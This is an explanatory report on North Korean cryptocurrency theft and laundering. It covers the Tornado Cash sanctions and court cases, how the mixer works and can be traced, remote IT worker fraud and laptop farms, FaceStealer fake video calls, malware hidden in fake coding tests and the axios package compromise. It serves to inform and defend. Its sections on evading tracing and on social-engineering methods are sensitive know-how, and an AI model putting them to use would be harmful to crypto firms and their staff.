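The large thefts also came mostly from one group. The team attributes ten of the 31 to TraderTraitor, and these account for 84% of the money. It attributes another nine to North Korean IT workers, many of whom take remote jobs under false names. Those nine brought in about $23 million, or 2% of the year's total.

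## The US sanctions on the Tornado Cash mixer

The Ronin thieves sent most of their ether through Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, citing its use by North Korean hackers. Earlier sanctions had named states, companies and people, but Tornado Cash was largely software that ran without anyone in charge. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors also brought criminal cases against the developers.

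### How the mixer works

Early mixers were businesses in which a customer sent coins to an operator, who sent back other people's coins. The customer had to trust the operator not to steal the money or keep records. Tornado Cash, which began in 2019, replaced the operator with programs stored on the blockchain. Each program runs a pool that accepts deposits of only one size (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether on Ethereum), so nobody can match withdrawals to deposits by their amounts.

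To make a deposit, the user's computer picks two random numbers, *k* and *r*, which together form a secret note. It puts them through a function *H* that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and sends the result, *C* = *H*(*k*, *r*), to the pool along with the coins. The pool adds *C* to a public list.

To withdraw, perhaps weeks later, the user names a new address, publishes *H*(*k*) and supplies a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets anyone verify that the user knows a *k* and *r* that produce one of the entries on the list, and that *H*(*k*) comes from the same *k*, without revealing anything else. The pool records each *H*(*k*) and does not pay on it twice. An observer can see that one of the depositors has withdrawn money, but not which one.

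*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) points out that users still have to pay a network fee to withdraw, and a new address has no ether to pay it. If the user sends some from an old address, the ledger connects the two. Users can instead hire a relayer, who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and keeps a small cut, for instance 0.02 ether out of 1.

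At first the developers could change the pools' code. They permanently gave up this ability in 2020, after a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to the appeals ruling on the sanctions, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Fifth Circuit, 2024). Since then the pools have paid anyone who supplies a valid proof. Nobody can close a pool, confiscate a deposit or add a list of banned users. But the developers still had a website that made the pools easy to use, and the register of relayers ran on code that could be changed.

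### Why a stolen fortune is hard to hide

Each user's privacy depends on how many others use the same pool. If only one person has put money in, the next withdrawal is theirs. If five people have, a guess at who made the withdrawal has a one in five chance of being right, and with 1,000 people the chance is one in 1,000.

A user's anonymity also depends on how careful the other users are. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 withdraw to addresses they had already used for deposits. An observer can rule them out, so each of the other 600 is hidden among fewer people. In *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025), the same Zurich researchers looked for such mistakes on three blockchains. They linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals to deposits because users had reused an address or sent money directly between their deposit and withdrawal addresses. When they also matched deposits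 with withdrawals that came soon afterwards, the share rose to as much as 34.7%. The timing matches were more common than chance would produce, but any single one could be wrong.

A large theft is also harder to hide in a mixer because many of the pool's deposits may be the thief's own. The 173,600 ether stolen from Ronin would take 1,736 deposits in the 100-ether pool. By June 2025, according to Cristodaro and colleagues, that pool had received 40,088 deposits and paid 38,794 withdrawals, so about 1,300 deposits were still in it. If thieves had added 1,736 more, they would have owned 57% of the pool, and an observer who guessed that any given withdrawal was stolen money would have been right more often than not. If the money from several hundred withdrawals later reached one address, very few depositors could have been its source. Thieves can lower these risks by withdrawing slowly, but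 then they have to wait for their money.

### The designation and the *Van Loon* case

The U.S. Treasury (2022) announced the sanctions on 8 August 2022. It said that Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million that the Lazarus Group had stolen from Ronin and more than $96 million from the Harmony theft. It accused the mixer of repeatedly failing to set up effective controls. The order prohibited Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash and covered its website and 37 of its programs, including at least twenty that nobody could change.

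The $7 billion figure probably counts most of the mixer's traffic as laundering. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that about 70% of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit. If the $7 billion was only the illicit 30%, the total would have been over $23 billion. Users had deposited about 4.7 million ether in the Ethereum pools by June 2025, which would be worth that much only at an average price of nearly $5,000, more than ether had ever traded for. Other coins and blockchains added too little to make up the difference. But the case against the mixer did not depend on this total, because $455 million for a nuclear weapons programme is serious by itself.

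Six users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. A federal court in Texas ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, comparing the pools to vending machines, which make a standing offer to anyone who puts money in.

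The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. The law behind the sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership requires at least some control, such as the right to keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even the developers could not shut them down, so the judges concluded that the pools were not property.

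The Treasury also argued that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. The court replied that a contract needs two parties, while a pool's user deals only with code. It also said the pools were tools for providing a service, not services themselves, and that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The judges acknowledged the danger of technology that nobody can control, but said that only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

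The ruling was narrow. Steptoe's *In Significant Win for Digital Asset Industry the Fifth Circuit Invalidates Sanctions* notes that the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, and that it suggested programs which someone can still change may count as property. This gives developers an incentive to give up the power to change their software, which puts it out of the Treasury's reach but also leaves them unable to shut out thieves.

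The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reports that the Treasury presented the removal as its own choice, citing "novel legal and policy issues". *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Treasury then argued that the lawsuit was moot, while the plaintiffs wanted a judgment that would stop it from reimposing the sanctions. The Texas court granted them that judgment in April.

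### The cases against the developers

Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, within days of the designation. A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. US prosecutors charged two other developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with money laundering and sanctions offences in August 2023. The U.S. Treasury (2023) sanctioned Semenov at the same time. The Treasury said the founders kept developing and promoting the mixer after learning that the Lazarus Group was laundering hundreds of millions of dollars through it.

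The case against the developers rests on what they knew and what they gained. Tornado Cash had its own token, TORN. A relayer who handled a withdrawal usually paid a fee to people who had locked up their TORN, so more withdrawals meant more fees, whoever made them. In *Van Loon*, the Treasury used a version of this argument to show that Tornado Cash profited from the pools. The Fifth Circuit found no evidence in the record that Tornado Cash itself received the fees, and noted that the unchangeable pools did not charge any.

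Supporters of the developers reply that publishing code is a form of speech, that many people have lawful reasons to want privacy, and that nobody should go to prison over transactions they had no power to stop. The last argument is strong for the pools but weaker for the website and the relayers, where the developers could have done more to turn away suspect users. But such checks would mostly have stopped people who needed the website, since skilled hackers could have sent their coins straight to the pools.

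In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations, so prosecutors could retry him on those. The conviction is disputed because the developers never held users' coins, and it is unclear whether someone can run a money transmitting business without holding the money.

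The law is clearer when an operator does hold the coins. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the older mixer Bitcoin Fog. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. That helps prosecutors who rely on tracing, but it does not settle whether work like Storm's is a crime.

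### Did the sanctions reduce use?

Use of the mixer fell sharply in the week of the announcement. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits had dropped by about 83% by the start of October. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study of Ethereum, found a 72% fall in transactions. Wu and Bear found a 97% fall in daily transactions in the mixer's main version, and Cristodaro and colleagues found falls of more than 90% within a month on Ethereum and two other blockchains.

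These studies had no unaffected mixer to compare with Tornado Cash. Wu and Bear found that use of Ethereum's privacy services as a whole also fell 48% during the sanctions period, so the other services were not a suitable comparison. But the sudden break on three separate blockchains in the same week makes the sanctions by far the most likely cause.

It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Cristodaro and colleagues concluded that activity never rebounded, even after the delisting, but their own counts suggest a partial recovery. Their two studies list about 183,500 deposits in the Ethereum pools by August 2024 and about 201,800 by June 2025, an increase of roughly 400 a week. The average before the sanctions can't have been above about 1,330 a week, because a higher rate would have produced more deposits than the August 2024 total. If the two counts are comparable, use between those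 dates was down by 70% at most from the pre-sanctions average.

The studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. This matters because a pool that still holds money can hide people even when few are using it. Cristodaro and colleagues reported that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their 200,000 ether within 18 months and kept shrinking, but their counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances rose above their earlier level in every pool except the largest, and Wu and Bear found that deposits continued to exceed withdrawals. The mixer's traffic seems to have fallen much more than its ability to hide people.

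The Treasury got this result without changing the code. Popular wallets blocked the mixer's website or showed warnings, and some companies that pass transactions to the network refused to handle its traffic. Ethermine, the Ethereum miner that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them, but others took its place. Most Ethereum blocks now come from specialist firms called builders, and Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. When the Texas court ruled for the Treasury in 2023, some large builders began leaving these transactions out, and just two builders then produced over half of the blocks that included them. A user needs only one willing builder, and other research that the study cites found that such refusals delayed payments by only seconds.

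### Who stayed, and where North Korea went

Lawful users seem to have left in greater numbers than criminals. Wu and Bear traced depositors' money and found that before the sanctions about 14% of depositors had received funds from centralised exchanges, most of which check their customers' identities. Afterwards the figure was under 3%. They also cite a 2025 study which found that attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum security incidents after the sanctions. Many of the remaining lawful users moved to Railgun, which since 2023 has checked deposits against lists of stolen and sanctioned coins, so users have to trust the companies that keep the lists. By 2025 Railgun handled about 70% of Ethereum mixer transactions.

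The share of North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency that passed through mixers rose from 21% in 2019 to 42% in 2020 and more than 65% in 2021, according to figures that the Fifth Circuit quoted. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, North Korea's hackers moved much of their laundering to Sinbad, a Bitcoin mixer with a human operator. In November 2023 the Treasury sanctioned Sinbad too, and police seized its website. The hackers then went back to Tornado Cash. UN investigators reported that in March 2024, while Tornado Cash was still under sanctions, the hackers used it to launder $147.5 million stolen from the exchange HTX.

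Wu and Bear write that by 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely switched from mixers to bridges and decentralised exchanges. These leave a more visible trail but can take far larger sums at once. The Bybit thieves relied mainly on THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains. But North Korean hackers turned to mixing again in 2026, using coinjoins, in which many users combine their payments in one Bitcoin transaction.

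## Remote IT workers and the state bodies that employ them

North Korea also has programmers who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names and hand most of their salaries to the state bodies that employ them. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that they earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024, a year in which North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion.

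### One agency for hackers, many for workers

The Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, commands the country's most capable hackers. One of its units, the 110 Research Institute, does much of the stealing. Other units mostly spy, though one, Andariel, also extorts ransoms to cover its running costs.

The names of the hacking groups overlap because outsiders named them before they understood how the bureau was organised. Many people have used "Lazarus Group" for almost any North Korean hackers. The monitoring team uses it only for the institute's four groups: Temp.Hermit, which it blames for the Bangladesh Bank theft; Citrine Sleet, which it blames for the Radiant Capital theft; TraderTraitor; and CryptoCore. Researchers now think TraderTraitor and CryptoCore were both behind the activity they used to call APT38. A TraderTraitor theft is therefore also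 an APT38 theft and a Lazarus theft, and anyone who adds up separate totals for the three names will count the same money more than once.

According to the monitoring team, the bureau formed a new unit in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, after separate units had succeeded in stealing from banks. Michael Barnhart gives a slightly different account, in which TraderTraitor is one arm of the unit that robbed Bangladesh Bank. Both could be right if the new unit recruited from the old one. The monitoring team cites only unpublished government information.

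The bureau runs some remote workers too, but most belong to other parts of the state:

| State body | Main role | Remote workers |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions Industry Department | Ballistic missiles | The largest number of worker companies, under its 313 General Bureau |
| Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Nuclear weapons | A company with teams in Shenyang and Dandong, China |
| Ministry of National Defense | Armed forces and arms sales | Teams in China, Russia, Laos and Tanzania |
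| Office 39 of the Workers' Party | Money for the leadership | A company of fifteen people in Dandong |
| Ministry of State Security | Internal security | Teams inside North Korea |

These bodies spend at least part of the wages on their own projects. Ryugyong, a company under the Munitions Industry Department, employs programmers in China and has also tried to buy propellers, batteries and cameras for drones. The monitoring team thinks the programmers' wages probably paid for some of this procurement.

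### Where the workers live, and how many there are

Little is publicly known about recruitment. Moranbong University supplies the Reconnaissance General Bureau with talented graduates, often from well-connected families. Some workers learn on the job. In Laos, for example, experienced members of one team taught newcomers programming and English before going home.

Workers abroad live in small groups. The fifteen people who work for Office 39 share a dormitory at a clothing factory near Dandong and build gambling websites in teams of four. A manager is responsible for each team's earnings and supplies its identity documents and payment accounts. The Ministry of State Security watches some of the teams to prevent defections.

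UN members had to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. China sent back groups of up to a few hundred workers, including programmers, during 2024, but it still hosts far more North Korean programmers than any other country. Russia planned to admit more, many of them on student visas. North Korea is also moving the work home, with help from Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies that have improved its internet connection.

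For early 2025, the monitoring team counted 1,000 to 1,500 programmers in China, 450 to 1,200 in North Korea and 150 to 300 in Russia. Laos and four African countries together had fewer than 100, and the team had no figure for Cambodia. These ranges add up to about 1,630 to 3,085 workers. In 2023, UN investigators estimated that there were 3,000 to 10,000 abroad, not counting those in North Korea. Some workers went home between the two estimates, but the monitoring team calls its own count conservative, so it probably missed some people. Employers' records can't show the true number, because one worker may hold several jobs and several workers may share one.

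### Getting hired and getting paid

The worker first needs the name of somebody a foreign company would hire. Some workers steal identities, while others buy or rent them. By 2024, brokers in Ukraine were selling packages of verified accounts for job and payment sites for $120 to $160, less than a typical worker earns in a day. One government's analysts think the workers like Ukrainian identities because Western employers want to help Ukrainians.

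Many workers then apply for contract jobs, which the FBI (2025) describes as a common way for them to get hired. A company that hires through a staffing agency may never meet the worker or check the documents itself.

The company usually posts a laptop to its new employee, so the worker needs an address in the right country. A paid helper there receives the laptop, connects it to the internet and lets the worker control it from abroad. A home with many such laptops is called a laptop farm. Helpers increasingly do more. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) quotes an FBI advisory from that October describing Americans appearing on camera, sitting interviews and taking drug tests for North Koreans. The workers look for people "facing financial stress" and often claim to be Chinese, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine.

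Many workers hold several jobs at once. In June 2024 a programmer in Laos was working for at least three US companies. Another, who in 2022 had become a senior manager at a US start-up, commissioned up to $250,000 of work from other North Koreans. According to the FBI advisory, workers now also pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job for a fraction of the salary. The worker keeps the difference and can hold more jobs than one person would have time to do.

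The workers' wages go to a helper's bank account or to a payment account in someone else's name. The money then passes through other people's accounts, and sometimes through cryptocurrency, mostly on its way to China. In late 2023 a North Korean banker in Shenyang used Chinese bank cards to move nearly $4 million, some of it for a remote worker. A Vietnamese company also converted about $2.5 million for one North Korean firm between 2023 and 2025, according to The Record. In October 2026 the US Treasury accused two Russians of converting about $3.5 million each for the same firm (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

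The monitoring team says workers must give half their income to the organisation that runs them, although the share varies. The government, superiors and outside partners take further cuts, and a worker may keep as little as 5 to 10%.

### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm for North Korean IT workers from her home in Arizona between October 2020 and October 2023. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes the case as one of the largest of its kind that US prosecutors have charged. The workers used 68 stolen American identities to get jobs at 309 US companies and two foreign ones, including a major television network, a carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer. They also tried and failed to get jobs at two government agencies, which the Arizona broadcaster AZPM identifies as Immigration and Customs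 Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service.

Chapman labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the name its supposed user had given. She posted 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, and investigators found more than 90 laptops in her home. She received the workers' wages in her own bank accounts, forged their names on payroll cheques and sent the money overseas. Tax reports listed much of the income under the names of people whose identities the workers had stolen, which left more than 70 Americans with false tax bills.

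The scheme brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* describes the jobs as paying six-figure salaries. If each job paid about $110,000 a year and was held by one worker at a time, the average job would have lasted about six months. The workers evidently lost jobs often and found new ones quickly.

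Chapman pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The judge also ordered her to forfeit about $284,000 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay a further $176,850. The second sum was what she had charged for her help, according to Fortune (2025), and was about 1% of what the scheme earned.

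Other helpers were cheap too. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Matthew Knoot, who ran a laptop farm in Nashville, received $15,100 for helping with jobs that paid more than $250,000. Erick Prince, a New York recruiter, made $89,000 from a group scheme that took in at least $943,000. Each got 18 months in prison in May 2026, bringing the number of Americans jailed for such help to at least nine.

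The raids continued in September 2026, when agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. In *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, Otto (2026) connects the raids to charges against 14 people and to $3 million that the workers earned from 70 US employers. But Greig notes that the Justice Department did not answer when asked whether the raids and the indictments were linked.

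### How much the wages come to

Published estimates vary widely. Gerut cites a UN range of $250 million to $600 million a year. The monitoring team's range for 2024 is $350 million to $800 million, slightly down from 2023. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives "nearly $800 million" for 2024, which is only the top of the monitoring team's range. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) has since presented $800 million as the schemes' yearly earnings.

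A simple check is to multiply the number of workers by their pay. The monitoring team puts average pay at $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year:

| Headcount | Workers | Total pay per year | If half goes to the state bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring team, early 2025 | 1,630 to 3,085 | $196 million to $370 million | $98 million to $185 million |
| One government's estimate for 2021 | 4,000 | $480 million | $240 million |
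| UN investigators, 2023 (abroad only) | 3,000 to 10,000 | $360 million to $1.2 billion | $180 million to $600 million |

The monitoring team's headcount is barely enough to account for the low end of its revenue estimate. To earn $800 million a year, 3,085 workers would each need to make about $21,600 a month. At $10,000 a month, it would take nearly 6,700 workers. The team doesn't explain the gap or say whether its estimate is what employers paid or what reached North Korea.

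The $10,000 average is doubtful. The monitoring team cites press reports for it, and it matches the minimum monthly quota that managers set, so it may describe what managers demand more than what workers earn. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, published by the North Korea specialists 38 North, gives typical pay as $3,500 to $10,000. In the monitoring team's text, however, $3,500 is the lowest target that one manager in Russia set for his workers, and the highest is $100,000.

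Figures for actual teams suggest that average pay could be lower than $10,000 a month. A team in Laos probably earned over $1.2 million between March 2023 and June 2024, or about $75,000 a month. If it had eight members, the minimum size of another team there, each brought in about $9,400 a month. Over the five years to mid-2024, the team earned only about $42,000 a month, or $5,200 each, again assuming eight members. The US Treasury said in October 2026 that six workers for another company had earned at least $750,000 since the start of 2025, or at least about $5,700 a month each. Some workers earn far less. One Russian company agreed to pay 25 programmers an average of at least $1,200 a month.

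US court cases cover only a small part of the money. Chapman's scheme earned about $5.7 million a year, so reaching even $350 million would take more than 60 schemes of that size. Investigators have found dozens of laptop farms, but most cases with published totals are much smaller than Chapman's. Much of the work is in Europe and Asia, or comes through freelance sites and needs no laptop farm. A total of a few hundred million dollars a year is plausible. The $800 million figure requires either a workforce at least twice as large as the monitoring team could find or much higher pay than the known teams earned.

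### Wages and thefts compared

In most recent years, the thefts have brought in more money than the IT workers have. At $120,000 each, 12,500 workers would need a full year to earn the roughly $1.5 billion that hackers took from Bybit in one theft.

Wages are a much steadier source of income than thefts. Three thefts made up 70% of the 2024 total, so a few failures would have greatly reduced it. Chapman's workers had 311 employers over three years, so losing any one of them made little difference to their income. Steady income matters most in a year without a large theft. TRM Labs had counted only about $200 million in thefts by mid-August 2023, and the remote workers may well have earned as much by then.

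Investigators start tracing a large theft as soon as someone notices the loss, whereas a salary is a payment the employer meant to make and looks like millions of others. But to collect each salary, a worker needs an identity, a payment account and often a helper, and any of these can fail. The people who go to prison are mostly the helpers, who are easier to arrest than workers in China or Russia.

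### Workers' use of AI

Workers use AI mainly to get hired. The monitoring team's 2025 report describes invented faces for their profiles and AI tools that help with their writing. One group accidentally exposed its files online, including false résumés, self-introduction scripts and model answers to interview questions. The monitoring team says the group's hackers used tools such as ChatGPT to build their identities. According to Fortune, workers in China and Russia use AI to build personas around real people's verified identities, which helps them pass background checks.

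The United States and ten allies updated the warning in July 2026. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) tells employers to look for video that seems manipulated or artificially generated, and for faces that do not match the photo on an identity card. It also lists clumsy translation as a sign of a false applicant, but warns that language models can now produce convincing profiles and messages. The alert recommends that job platforms interview people in person, but reports that workers are increasingly likely to send a hired stand-in.

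In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned a North Korean company that it said had helped remote IT workers use AI to apply for jobs at US firms.

The official warnings say much less about AI in the work itself. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that North Korean users, some linked to CryptoCore, had used its tools to debug code, but the report concerned hackers at least as much as salaried programmers. The workers probably use AI to write software, as other programmers do, but they still pay human freelancers to do the work and to apply for as many vacancies as possible.

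CrowdStrike, a security company, investigated 33 cases of North Korean remote IT workers inside companies in March 2025 and 45 in March 2026. AI may have contributed to the rise, but better detection would also raise the count.

### When the employee steals

An employee can see things that an outside hacker would have to break in to reach. In June 2025 US prosecutors charged people over schemes in which workers had used their access to take sensitive information and cryptocurrency from their employers, HR Dive reported. (Hackers who pose as recruiters to reach people already employed at cryptocurrency firms use a different method.)

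Extortion is also common. WaterISAC, which circulates security warnings among US water utilities, quotes a January 2025 FBI notice about workers who held stolen data to ransom after their employers discovered who they were. The security company Mandiant told the monitoring team that such attempts had increased since late October 2024. Before then, dismissed workers had often tried to get another of their invented identities hired by the same company. Mandiant suggests that workers made threats instead when they suspected the employer knew who they were, because they no longer had a job to protect. According to the FBI, some workers were paying helpers in the United States to threaten companies in person by October 2026.

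The largest theft by an employee failed. On 26 March 2024, a developer at Munchables, a blockchain game, took about 17,400 ether, worth $62.5 million. Investigators believe the developer was probably North Korean. The game ran on Blast, a small blockchain. Third-party bridges could move only 3 ether at a time off Blast, so moving the whole sum would have taken about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own bridge had no such limit but made users wait 14 days. The thief cashed out $6,220, talked to Blast's creator and gave the money back the next day.

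38 North uses this case to criticise the monitoring team's report, though it considers the report one of the most detailed on the subject. It argues that the report treats remote workers as an extension of the hacking units, when many may be running something closer to a business. The Munchables developer could write blockchain software but, unlike the specialists in TraderTraitor, had little idea how to launder money. 38 North also says the report never makes clear whether the workers' main purpose is to earn wages, or whether their cooperation with hackers is planned or occasional.

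The figures for 2024 support 38 North on the first point. Thefts that the monitoring team attributes to remote workers brought in about $23 million that year, far less than even a low estimate of the workers' wages. But the remote workers and the hackers overlap. Workers at an animation studio in Dalian were in contact with known hackers and used many of the same helpers, including a Chinese man who lent his identity for accounts.

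38 North's other main criticism is that the report lists many ways of moving wages without showing how they fit together, so governments can't tell which helpers North Korea could easily replace. Some evidence on this comes from the 2024 arrest in Poland of Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had supported at least 300 workers with laptop farms and false accounts. The monitoring team reports widespread disruption among those workers, but the specific losses it lists are jobs at two US companies.

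## Fake interviews and fake video calls as ways into crypto firms

Hackers can get into a cryptocurrency company without being hired there by fooling an employee. In November 2026 US officials described a North Korean campaign, which the FBI calls FaceStealer, that did this with staged video calls. The hackers secretly film each victim through the webcam to play the footage to the next one. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) put the losses at more than $400 million in 18 months.

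The FBI lists seven names for this group, including CryptoCore and APT38. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says CryptoCore is closely related to TraderTraitor but approaches more people with somewhat less skill.

### How a FaceStealer call works

Suppose the hackers have broken into the computer of Ana, who works at a cryptocurrency fund. They have searched it for wallets and recovery phrases, the lists of words that wallet software can use to regenerate private keys. They have also copied her chat history, locked her out of her Telegram account and filmed her while she waited for a video call to start.

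The hackers pose as Ana in a message to her friend Ben and suggest a call to catch up or discuss an investment. They can read the friends' old conversations, so they know what Ana would plausibly write. Ben agrees and receives an invitation through a real scheduling service. Shortly before the call, he gets a link that looks like a Zoom or Teams address but leads to the hackers' copy of the site. His webcam starts recording when he clicks the link.

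Ben then sees Ana on the screen, often with several other people, all of them recordings of earlier victims. "Ana" writes in the meeting's chat that the others can't hear him and tells him to fix it by clicking on an update, running a script or pasting text into his computer's command window. Doing so installs software that records what he types, captures his screen, copies the browser files that keep him logged in to websites and lets the hackers return later.

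The invented fault gives Ben a reason to install something, and it also explains why the people in the recordings don't answer him. Footage of someone waiting silently for a call to begin looks much like footage of someone who can't hear. The extra participants add pressure, because Ben seems to be the only person with a problem.

The hackers can now take any coins they find, or use Ben's access to his employer's network. In several cases they waited between a few months and more than a year for a wallet's balance to grow. The owner may notice nothing in the meantime, because copying a private key leaves the original in place.

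### Why each victim leads to more

Ben's computer gives the hackers a new recording, a new list of contacts and an account that his friends trust. If Ana and Ben know the same people, the hackers can show both of them in the next fake meeting. Ben can't warn anyone from his Telegram account if the hackers have locked him out of it.

The FBI says that the pool of targets grows exponentially. That requires each victim to lead to more than one new victim on average. If the hackers approach 50 of each victim's contacts and fool 4%, each victim leads to two more, and the tenth round alone produces over 1,000. If they fool only 1%, every two victims lead to one more and the scheme soon dies out. With 50 contacts each, the scheme grows only if the hackers fool more than 2%, so a warning that makes people slightly more careful could have a large effect.

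The number of victims can't keep doubling for long, because people in the cryptocurrency industry share many contacts and somebody has to arrange each call and guide the target through the fix. The FBI has seized more than 900 recordings. Going from one victim to 900 in 18 months would mean doubling about every eight weeks, but the hackers may have started with several victims or begun earlier. Greig reports that the FBI has not been able to identify the first victim.

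The hackers were certainly using parts of the method before then. In early 2025 CryptoCore took over the email account of the chief executive of an Indian cryptocurrency gaming company. According to the monitoring team, the hackers used the account to write to more than 250 people over the next month, and some of the messages linked to fake meetings. The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) notes that the security company Kaspersky described an overlapping campaign in October 2025, a year before the FBI's warning.

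Much of the money may have come from individuals, whose losses are easy to miss. The monitoring team's list of thefts runs to September 2025. It attributes about $82 million in thefts since the start of 2024 to CryptoCore, but none after February 2025. The FBI's 18-month period began around May 2025, so either the hackers took most of the $400 million after September, or the list omits much of it.

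US authorities also seized the cloud servers behind the scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea’s Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency* (2026). The seizure should slow the hackers, but they may have other copies of the recordings, and it does not protect wallets whose keys they have already copied.

### Fake recruiters and coding tests

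Hackers used a fake job offer to get into Sky Mavis before the Ronin theft, and a fake job test to get into DMM Bitcoin's wallet supplier. A job test disguises malicious software particularly well because programmers expect an employer to send them code to run. Someone secretly looking for a new job is also unlikely to ask their current employer's security staff to check the code.

According to the monitoring team, CryptoCore hackers posed as recruiters and personnel managers in 2024 and contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in over a dozen countries. They invited people to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and sent them skills tests with malware hidden in the code. Employees of at least three companies ran the code. Those companies, M2 Exchange, Ripio and ALEX Lab, lost about $25 million in total. That is roughly $21,000 for every person contacted,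 so the campaign was well worth the effort even if almost everyone ignored the messages.

The malicious code in a test is often in a package, a piece of ready-made code that the test downloads. Programmers get most JavaScript packages from npm, a free public registry, and CryptoCore uploaded dozens of malicious packages there. An applicant could read every line of the test itself and still miss the malicious code in a package it installs.

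Hackers probably used a fake job test to reach a developer at Bybit's wallet supplier as well. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* reports that a fake interview preceded the Binance theft. It also reports that the hackers did not use FaceStealer in that theft, but an FBI agent told Greig's publication that it was still unclear whether they had.

Some approaches don't involve a job. Before the Radiant Capital theft, a hacker posed as a former contractor and asked a developer there for feedback on a document about a new project. The hacker had to imitate the contractor's website and hope the developer believed it. FaceStealer removes much of the doubt by using the real person's account and face.

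### The axios package

A malicious coding test infects the computer of whoever runs it. If hackers instead alter a package that thousands of companies already use, those companies' computers will download the malware as a routine update. The monitoring team describes an early North Korean example from 2023, when hackers used a compromised trading program to break into 3CX, a telephone software company, and then tampered with 3CX's software.

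In March 2026 hackers briefly did this to axios, a popular JavaScript package that programs use to send and receive data over the internet. They had first approached its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, about two weeks earlier. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces Saayman's account.

Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. The workspace had channels where "staff" shared LinkedIn posts, and what Saayman presumed were fake profiles of the team and other open-source maintainers. The hackers then arranged a Teams meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. Saayman saw a message saying that something on the computer was out of date, assumed it had to do with Teams, and installed it. This gave the hackers control of the computer and Saayman's npm account.

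At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the hackers published a version of axios with one addition, an instruction to download a second package containing a backdoor. They altered an older branch of axios in the same way about 40 minutes later. Users noticed almost at once and posted warnings, but the hackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another contributor raised the alarm at 01:38 and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

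The malicious code was available for less than three hours, but some companies installed it. The security company NVISO found traces of it on several clients' systems, mainly developers' own computers, according to its report *The Axios npm supply chain incident*. The monitoring software company Datadog acknowledged that the incident had affected several components it maintains.

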